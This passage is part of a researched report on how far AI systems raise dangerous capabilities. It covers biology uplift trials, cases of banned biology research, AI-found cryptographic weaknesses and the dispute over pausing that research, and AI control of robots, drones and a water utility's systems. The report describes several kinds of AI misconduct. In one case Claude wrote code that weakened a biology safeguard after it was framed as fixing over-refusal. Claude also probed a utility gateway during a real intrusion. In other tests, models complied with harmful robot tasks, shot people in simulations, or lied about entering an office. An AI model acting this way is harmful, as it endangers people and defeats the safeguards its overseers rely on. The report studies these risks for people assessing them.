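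The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), an uplift ratio of 0.79. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in the completion rate to a rate more than two and a half times as high.

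The interval is this wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 percent. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence that there was no effect.

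The AI group did better on the less demanding measures. Of the people with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

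The participants' records suggest why so much help led to so few completed tasks. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. People with AI requested materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

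Active Site made the trial easier than a real attempt by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, splitting the project into separate tasks, and using models without safety classifiers. But participants also faced restrictions that a determined group would not, since they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask anyone for help.

### Why computer-based tests show a larger effect

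Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people for Scale AI, an AI data and testing company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one longer task each, either with AI or with only the internet. The work covered eight sets of biology problems, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

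Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give for that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer against a wrong one were about 5 to 95 without AI and 17 to 83 with it, which is roughly four times as high. The uplift ratio, which compares success rates, is about 17/5, or 3.4. That is still a large effect, and it is above the top of the laboratory trial's interval.

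On one set of questions about practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. The scores are low because an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement from a list and no false ones. A list of five statements has 32 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3 percent of the time, and novices without AI did barely better. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert results. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which would make the comparison unfair to them if the novices took longer.

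Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Claude Opus 4, so the models can't explain much of the gap between the results. The kind of work is a more likely reason. A test question is already fully worded, often in technical terms that an expert chose, and the work ends once the person has an answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, recognise whether the advice makes sense, and carry it out by hand. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't.

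How much AI helps also depends on what people could use instead. Internet searches were of little use for hard multiple-choice questions, but they were much more useful in the laboratory, where a video can show exactly how to handle a flask of cells. One of Zhang and colleagues' own tasks fits this explanation. Everyone who attempted a long virology design problem received the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared, with average scores of 53.4 percent with it and 58.2 percent without. AI may help novices largely by finding the right source. However, the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and models sometimes refused to help, so the result is inconclusive.

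Novices may also be poor at using AI. On many of the written tests, a model working alone beat a novice working with a model. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more heavily were no better at growing cells, and 40 percent never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Better training might raise the uplift.

Zhang and colleagues are most alarmed that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since the participants were answering test questions on dual-use biology, many of which a developer might reasonably allow. The result does show that safeguards were rarely an obstacle to getting the kind of expertise the tests covered.

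Earlier uplift trials were much smaller, often with only eight to ten participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic's own trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Newer models have since surpassed all the models tested in these studies. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors with DNA sequences, and such errors were one of the main obstacles in their trial. Their result is a useful baseline for 2025, but it can't establish how much a novice would gain from a model released in late 2026.

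### Five biology cases

Anthropic describes the people in its five biology cases as working scientists. It banned the accounts it found but writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." All of the scientists were in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and they or their suppliers had disguised their locations.

| Subject | Purpose of the research | Help from Claude | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
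| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | To study changes that could make the virus spread more easily or evade immunity | None with the grant application, which a classifier blocked; later, editing | The work continued and the platform's operator regained access |
| Bird flu | To learn how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease | Study design, data analysis, interpretation and editing, from weaker models only | A plan at an early stage, with limited uplift |
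| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | To find out how the viruses disable the body's defences | A complete draft of a grant application | Finished in about an hour, with no block |
| Animal venoms | To develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to generate improved ones | Largely unhindered until the ban |
| Toxins and a protein from a dangerous virus | Mostly medical, within a national research programme | Redesign by computer and help with progress reports | Largely unhindered until the ban |

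The safeguards worked best where the danger was most obvious. In the bird flu case, they prevented the researcher from using stronger models for the high-risk work, so the researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models mainly provided clerical help with analysis, ideas and design. The researcher's group probably had physical access to the virus, so the work was not purely theoretical.

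The chikungunya case shows how a refusal can send a user elsewhere. The grant application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, for work planned at a military research institute. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the platform's developer changed the service to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. The developer presented this change to Claude as a way to deal with excessive refusals, so Claude wrote much of the code and thereby helped weaken a safeguard on biology requests. Claude also edited later documents from the same research, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

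The orthopoxvirus application focused on weakening a virus by removing a gene, a common aim in vaccine research that a safeguard could plausibly allow. But knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen that ability. Claude Opus 5 drafted the hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and backup plans in an hour, which is very fast for this work, but we can't tell from the speed whether the experiments would succeed.

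The venom and toxin projects involved new molecules and trained researchers, so they fell largely outside a classifier meant to keep known weapons from novices. The venom catalogue included molecules that act on targets for both pain relief and paralysis. In the toxin project, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and the viral proteins vague in official progress reports. That looks suspicious, but scientists also hide details to protect unpublished work, and the motive is unclear from the reports alone.

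In 2022, Urbina and colleagues used a specialised AI model meant for designing medicines to design toxic molecules instead. A chemist would still have had to make the molecules. By 2026, the researcher in the venom case could use a general-purpose AI system to help build the design software itself. The laboratory work is still necessary, but the specialised software may now be easier to obtain.

These cases are stronger evidence of demand than of uplift. Researchers at state-supported institutions wanted American models enough to use intermediaries to get them. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not take the cases as evidence that Claude has worsened an imminent biological threat. But these scientists already had the laboratories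 and practical skills that the novices in Cambridge lacked, so the novices' modest results are little reassurance about the scientists.

### Why codebreaking suits AI

Modern encryption relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 and get 3,233, but finding those two numbers from 3,233 takes longer. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on this difference, using numbers hundreds of digits long. Nobody has proved that the reverse calculation has to be hard, but cryptographers trust RSA because many capable people have failed to find a practical shortcut.

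Cryptographers test encryption by trying to break it, and any weakness they find can warn defenders or help a spy. This work avoids most of the obstacles of a biology laboratory because an AI system can read about a method, suggest a weakness, write a program to test the idea and examine the result without anyone touching a sample. Large calculations still need a lot of computing power, but leading AI companies have plenty of it.

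In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two discoveries that the company's researchers had made with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The other discovery was a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full version has. Neither discovery affected any system in use.

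Some of these results are much easier to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result, a subtler gain in speed, is harder to check. Cryptographers need no manual skill for this work and can write proofs that a computer checks, but human experts often still have to make sure that a proof states the right claim.

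A mathematical advance may also make no practical difference. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, stresses that weakening the assumption behind a system does not necessarily break the system. Suppose a cipher has 2^128 possible keys, and someone finds an attack a thousand times faster than trying them all. The attack would still take about 2^118 steps, and a computer performing a trillion steps a second would need about ten million billion years to finish. The discovery would matter to cryptographers but would not put anyone's messages at risk.

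### The weaknesses found in late 2026

Two sets of findings that are easy to confuse became public within a week. On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, is based on lattice problems. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, assessed the results in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) and found that the new attack applies to certain structured lattices and would need a quantum computer of astronomical size to threaten today's systems. The work did not improve known attacks that use ordinary computers against mainstream lattice systems.

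The other findings concern encryption already in use. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the government, urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography for national security systems. It said AI companies had reported discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026). The article's headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, overstates this, since a discovery can affect a system's security without breaking it.

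Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

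The companies did not publish their methods, so outsiders can't check these findings as they can check the attack on HAWK. The secrecy is understandable, but it means the public has to rely on the companies and the government. The companies' plans are some evidence that they take the problem seriously. They had expected to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

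VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a more worrying account than the joint statement. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is compatible with the claim that there was no immediate threat, but it suggests that the remaining protection depends partly on how much computing power it would take to break encryption.

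Some of the damage could come later, because an adversary can copy encrypted data today and store it until a way to read it exists. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Better encryption protects new messages but not copies already made.

### The dispute over slowing the research

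Accounts conflict on what the government asked the companies to do. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reported on December 8 that the agency disputed accounts that it had asked for a pause. The joint statement didn't announce a pause, and it endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

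Goldwasser supports caution about publishing discoveries but opposes slowing down discovery itself. If a finding threatens systems in use, she thinks researchers should tell those responsible and give them time to respond. She argues against slowing down because cryptography became strong through decades of open research and attempts to break it. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. If American researchers stop, others may find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, although her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

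Willison (2026) quotes a related argument from July about timing. People are already replacing RSA and other older cryptographic methods, and are still considering new ones such as HAWK. Weaknesses found now can influence which methods people adopt, but they would be far harder to deal with if found after everyone had switched. This argument assumes that AI won't undermine all the hard problems cryptographers might rely on.

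The case for a pause rests on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to advance its own. A company that finds a weakness has something worth stealing, even if it publishes nothing. Goldwasser's point about rival researchers doesn't fully address this concern, because a stolen result could save a rival years of work.

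The value of a pause therefore depends on how far behind those rivals are. If they are a few months from the same discoveries, a pause gives defenders little protection and deprives them of early warning, but if they are several years behind, it could allow time to replace vulnerable systems before anyone can attack them. The companies' published statement doesn't settle this, and much of the relevant evidence is probably secret. A pause would also help only if governments and companies used the time to change their encryption, which they can start doing without knowing exactly what the AI found.

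## How AI controls robots, drones and industrial plants

The novices in the biology trial had to do their laboratory work by hand, and often failed. A general-purpose AI system can do some physical work itself if someone connects it to a robot, a drone or the controls of an industrial plant. How well it does this work depends heavily on the type of connection, which also affects how easily a person can stop it.

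### Three routes from a model to a machine

A model can write a control program, which is ordinary code that reads a machine's sensors and controls its motors. For example, a program might start a pump when a water tank is less than 30 percent full and stop it at 90 percent. The program runs without the model, so the pump would keep working even if someone switched the model off.

A model can also call the machine's functions as tools. Many robots accept commands such as "walk forward at half a metre per second", and their built-in software handles balance and motor control. The model works in the usual agent loop, receiving a new camera picture after each command. Anthropic proposed something similar in an unsuccessful entry to a $100 million Pentagon competition in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*, Claude would have turned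 a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions for a group of drones, without choosing targets or making decisions about weapons. People would have been able to monitor the system and shut it down.

The third route is a vision-language-action model, which developers train on images, instructions and robot movements. Given camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove", it outputs the robot arm's movements one small step at a time until the task is finished. The robotics company Physical Intelligence adapts its model to new household tasks by fine-tuning it on data collected for each task.

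| Route | Speed | Reliability in tests | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control program | As fast as the machine needs, because the model has already done its part | Good for connecting to sensors and simple movement, poor for humanoid robots | Reading and testing the code beforehand, then an emergency stop |
| Tool calls | One command every few seconds | Good for short trips, poor when the model has to remember where it is | Approving each command, or leaving out dangerous ones |
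| Vision-language-action model | Fast enough for continuous arm movement | Good on familiar tasks, poor on new ones | Limits on force, speed and area, and an emergency stop |

Tool calls give people the most opportunities to intervene, partly because they are slow. A person can't approve every small movement of a robot arm, and few people will read a thousand lines of code before each run. But builders can combine the routes, for instance by having a language model supervise a vision-language-action model. People may also stop checking commands once the system seems reliable. Programmers approved nearly every action of early coding agents, but now they often let agents work alone for long periods.

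### How 12 models performed with each connection

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from five developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of the tests used simulated robots, and a few used a real robot dog.

Keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 corrections a second. The language models that Berman and colleagues tested could respond only once every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while each model worked out its next move. Even then, the models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly.

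Control programs did better because they don't have to wait for a model to respond. Several models wrote programs that kept the simulated dog balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough for the researchers to consider it stable. Models could also set up the training of a small neural network to control the robot. In four-hour sessions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best networks. However, no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from a collapsed position by any of these methods.

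Tool calls let the models use existing software to walk a robot dog. On 11 navigation tasks, the best model, Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. Models could walk the dog to a marked table but often lost track of its position, and a compass reading improved every model's score. Models also struggled with a robot arm, completing between 0 and 5.5 percent of a set of kitchen tasks when they directed the hand themselves. On ten of those tasks, a pointer showing what an object was and how far away it was raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 percent.

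The language models' success rate rose much further when they supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, but they all did worse than MolmoAct alone because they overrode good movements too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a language model by itself underestimates what it can do with a competent controller.

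The models made some elementary mistakes when controlling a real robot dog. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a rubbish bin was safely to one side, then walked the dog into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and ran the dog at the door. In both cases, someone stopped the robot. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors.

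These results date from July 2026, and general-purpose models have improved since. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) cites two studies in which OpenAI's Astra, a model not built specifically for robots, beat the best vision-language-action models at handling objects.

### Project Fetch: eight people, a robot dog and a beach ball

To use an unfamiliar robot, a person first has to get it to respond to a computer. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment on how much AI helps with this. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a commercial robot dog fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude. The teams started with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then wrote their own control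 software, then tried to make the dog find and retrieve the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. Online instructions for this varied in accuracy, and some led the team without Claude to reject the easiest method until the organisers gave it a hint.

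AI was less useful for some other tasks. The team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the dog and at tracking its position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, but some of it was a distraction. Members of both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a quiz about the robot's software.

The team using Claude also nearly caused an accident. It told its robot dog to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. The program did exactly what the team had asked, so the only remaining safeguard was a person close enough to reach the robot.

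Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, published in June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working largely alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, entered the first instruction, and approved commands and the move from one task to the next. Over three trials, Claude took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, about 19 times as long, and the team without it had taken 361 minutes, about 38 times as long.

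Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. People using the handheld controller had managed this by nudging the ball, watching where it went and adjusting the next nudge. One Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was physically capable of it.

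The first phase had only two teams, and its participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people. The times from the second phase also exaggerate Claude's advantage over a specialist, since the human teams spent much of the day learning how to connect to the robot. But most people who might misuse a robot aren't specialists either, and Claude largely removed the obstacle of connecting to it. Throughout, the manufacturer's software handled the difficult task of keeping the robot dog on its feet.

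### Drone-Bench: finding and following a person

Anthropic then worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, on a task in which a small drone had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Rescue workers could use this ability to look for a missing person, but a stalker or repressive government could use it for surveillance.

Andon Labs divided the task into five parts and reproduced each in simulation, so it could test models much faster than with a real drone. In this benchmark, Drone-Bench, a model has to map the office from video, locate the drone on that map, fly it between rooms, recognise the person from a reference photo, and keep the drone at a steady distance as the person moves. The baseline to beat was software written with coding agents by Andon's staff, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists. That software had completed the whole task on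 a real drone.

Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models got further. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached or passed the human-AI standard on every part except reconstruction, the step that turns video into a map. The best score there was about 47 percent of the standard.

The weakness in reconstruction was enough to make a real flight fail. Fable 5 followed a person more closely than Andon's own software did, but errors in its map made its estimates of the drone's position wrong. It mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the drone into it. Because the parts of the task depend on one another, better maps alone might make such a flight succeed, so the separate scores for each part are useful as an early warning.

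The models were also inconsistent. In ten simulated runs of each part, at least one run reached the standard on four of the five parts, but even Fable 5's average reached it on only three. On past trends, models' average performance reaches the level of their first best run about six months later. The tests covered only slow indoor flight, with a single floor plan and a few people. Anthropic had no access to the benchmark, which makes it less likely that the company trained its models to pass it.

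### Simulated drone weapons

In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026), Anthropic tested AI models on more plainly military tasks with simulated drones. Four Claude models and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote guidance, navigation and control software for a small simulated drone and revised it after each test flight. The tasks were to hit a vehicle, release a payload over a target, and reach a destination when GPS was missing or giving false readings.

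| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a parked, highly visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hitting a moving vehicle | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hitting a vehicle, all nine settings together | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Payload within 5 metres of a stationary target | Nearly 100% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 83% | 92% |
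| Payload within 5 metres of a moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under 50% |
| Payload within 5 metres of a moving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The models hit the vehicle much less often as conditions became more realistic. When it was hard to see against its background, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8 percent of launches. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys.

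Navigation without GPS was even harder. With a clean signal, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route, usually stopping within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 got within five metres on about a third of its flights, while Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 kept using bad readings and ended up more than 100 metres away. All the models did poorly when false readings drifted slowly, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

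The results for hitting a vehicle probably underestimate the finished software because they count every launch, including early ones before the code worked. A model that missed four times and then hit eight times in a row would score 67 percent, even though its final version had never missed. The rankings are also less certain than they look. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each setting, and the launches in a trial used successive versions of the same code, so they were not independent. Opus 5's lead over Mythos Preview on the parked vehicle, about 48 hits to 42 out of 60, could easily be luck, but its lead on the moving one, 28 to 12, is more convincing.

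Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because they worked without internet access or a human partner and had only a few test flights. This seems right for the programming but less certain for the flying, since the simulated images were far simpler than real ones, and software that works in a simulator can fail on real hardware. Anthropic concedes that there is no substitute for testing real equipment, and it didn't measure uplift. Its main evidence that the ability matters outside a simulator is that it has caught people using Claude in real weapons projects.

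### The intrusion at a Mexican water utility

A water plant's operational technology already controls its pumps and valves, so an attacker can interfere with the plant without a robot. An attacker who has broken into the utility's office computers can try to reach this technology from there.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security, which recovered the attacker's files, asked the industrial security company Dragos to help examine an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

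In January 2026, after getting into the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running a gateway, which is software that passes data between the plant and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. The attacker had shown no interest in plant controls and no real knowledge of them, but Claude identified the gateway as a valuable target and looked for a way in. It read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the plant's controls.

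Dragos found no new industrial attack capability either. Claude used well-known methods but put them into practice quickly. It wrote a 17,000-line set of attack tools and kept revising it as parts failed. It identified the gateway within hours of the break-in, which Dragos says would usually take a person much longer.

Dragos found that the techniques weren't sophisticated, although Cybersecurity Dive (2026) called the episode a "sophisticated takeover attempt". WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a warning from a security information service for the water industry, concludes that AI gives more attackers the ability to target plant controls. This is plausible, since Claude supplied knowledge that the attacker seemed to lack, but one failed attempt can't show how many others could do the same. Even with the right password, the attacker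 would have had to work out how to cause harm through the gateway and get past any safety systems in the plant. Claude might have helped with that too, but the attacker never reached that stage.

Dragos advises utilities to watch for intruders inside their plant networks as well as try to keep them out. The company sells products for this purpose, so it stands to gain from the advice, but its reasoning is sound because faster attackers leave defenders less time between a break-in at the office and an attempt on the plant. In Monterrey, though, a password that wasn't on Claude's list was enough to stop the attempt on the plant.

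### Rehearsing an attack on a simulated plant

Defenders had already used similar abilities on a simulated water treatment plant in the summer of 2025. Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built ALOHA, an agent that uses Claude to recreate known attacks. Security specialists recreate attacks to test whether their defences would stop them next time. They usually start with only a written account of the attack, which programmers can spend weeks turning into something they can run.

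With ALOHA, a specialist describes the attack in plain English, and the agent rebuilds the steps and runs them against an isolated copy of the target. The specialist then improves the defences and runs the attack again. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that handling an attack of more than 100 steps on the simulated plant took three hours instead of the usual weeks.

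Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes an exercise with Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models had already surpassed by the time of publication. The researchers gave the model a scaffold with some ready-made tools. When one of these tools failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude switched to another known method without being told to. This ability to change methods after a failure could also help an attacker.

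The laboratory measured the three hours but only estimated the weeks, since it doesn't report having a human team rebuild the same attack for comparison. Still, the saving is important unless it is greatly exaggerated. In both the exercise and the Monterrey intrusion, Claude turned known methods into working tools within hours. The laboratory's researchers also had permission, a description of a complete attack and a plant that nobody depended on for water.

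### Cost, hardware and reliability

Robots are still expensive compared with human workers. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), an index covering the US economy, estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks, mostly in limited settings. But they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

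The Korean journalist 최 (2026) explains in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that this forecast assumes robot prices fall by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, a robot would still cost about 30 percent of today's price after 40 years. A robot that could do a welder's whole job, including moving large parts and climbing ladders, would currently cost about five times as much as the welder. Its price would take more than 50 years to fall to the welder's cost, if wages stayed the same.

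These estimates are a better guide to employment than to misuse. An employer compares the cost of a robot with years of wages, but someone planning an attack might need a machine for only an afternoon, and consumer drones are already cheap. High prices limit misuse indirectly by reducing the number of capable robots that someone could take over. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at about 5 million, mostly built for a single repetitive job. Shipments of humanoid robots are projected to grow from about 2,500 in 2024 to 82,000 in 2026.

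Robot hands are another limit. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that handling objects is the "core unsolved problem in robotics". In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 handling tasks in five categories, such as opening doors, most of which would be trivial for an eight-year-old. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its existing model to try them and completed the hardest task in three categories. Its robot was physically unable to do the hardest tasks in the other two, so a better model wouldn't have been enough. A metal tool would have made one of them possible.

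A robot also has to work reliably. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that gets 99 percent of its movements right will still make 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. It would finish a job of 50 movements in a row without a mistake only about 61 percent of the time. That error rate rules out many uses in hospitals and homes, but it's less of an obstacle to misuse, since a stalker with a drone can try again after a failed flight and may not care what the drone damages.

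### Whether safeguards for text work on machines

Safeguards that developers built for text carry over only partly to physical action. In September 2026 Robocurve, an independent testing group, published RoboHarm, a test that gave three models control of a real two-armed robot. The testers asked each model to do five dangerous tasks, such as stabbing a baby doll or pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, 20 times each. Downing (2026) reported in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* that the testers didn't need any special tricks to get past the models' safeguards.

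OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97 percent of trials and succeeded in about six out of ten attempts, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on the test. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 20 percent of trials and completed the task in 34 percent. The third model, a vision-language-action model named MolmoAct2, never refused but completed the task in only 6 percent of trials. Its low score reflects a lack of skill, so a more capable version without safeguards could be more dangerous.

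In *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, Popular AI (2026) counted only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. Twenty of them came from one model, Fable 5.1, which refused one task every time, so its refusals seem to reflect an objection to that request more than general caution. Compliance is harder to defend when the task was to put a can of compressed air on a stove than when it was to stab a doll, which arguably harms nobody and which a model may have recognised as a doll.

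Models can also cause harm because they misunderstand their surroundings. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five recent Claude models six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then as simulations in which the models controlled a robot. The models nearly always acted safely in the written scenarios but did so much less often in the simulations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied in 62 of 100 that it had entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often such things would happen in a real home, but they show that a model can pass a written safety test and still be unsafe when controlling a robot.

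Models also differ in how they behave when nobody asks them to do harm. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models to deliver a package with a simulated robot that happened to have a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance. In 20 of 30 runs, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker, which some people might defend. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, so models can avoid such behaviour, at least in these situations.

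George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Today that research on aligning chatbots with human values had made substantial progress, but research on aligning robots had not. One response is to check the machine's actions as well as the user's words. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six leading models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with physical robots, and found generally high rates of harm. Huang then added a separate model that reviews the task at the start, each action before the robot carries it out, and any step that the robot couldn't undo. This reduced harm for all six models, and they could still do most of their legitimate work with little extra time.

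*On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025), an earlier study of models that choose how hard a robot should push or twist, found a less favourable trade-off, in which safeguards reduced helpful actions along with harmful ones. The force a robot needs to loosen a stuck jar lid is also enough to hurt someone's wrist. Huang's checks may avoid some of this problem because they take account of what the camera shows, although Huang designed both the checks and the test. Someone who owns the robot and runs its software could also remove the checks.

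## Projects that combine software, research and machine control

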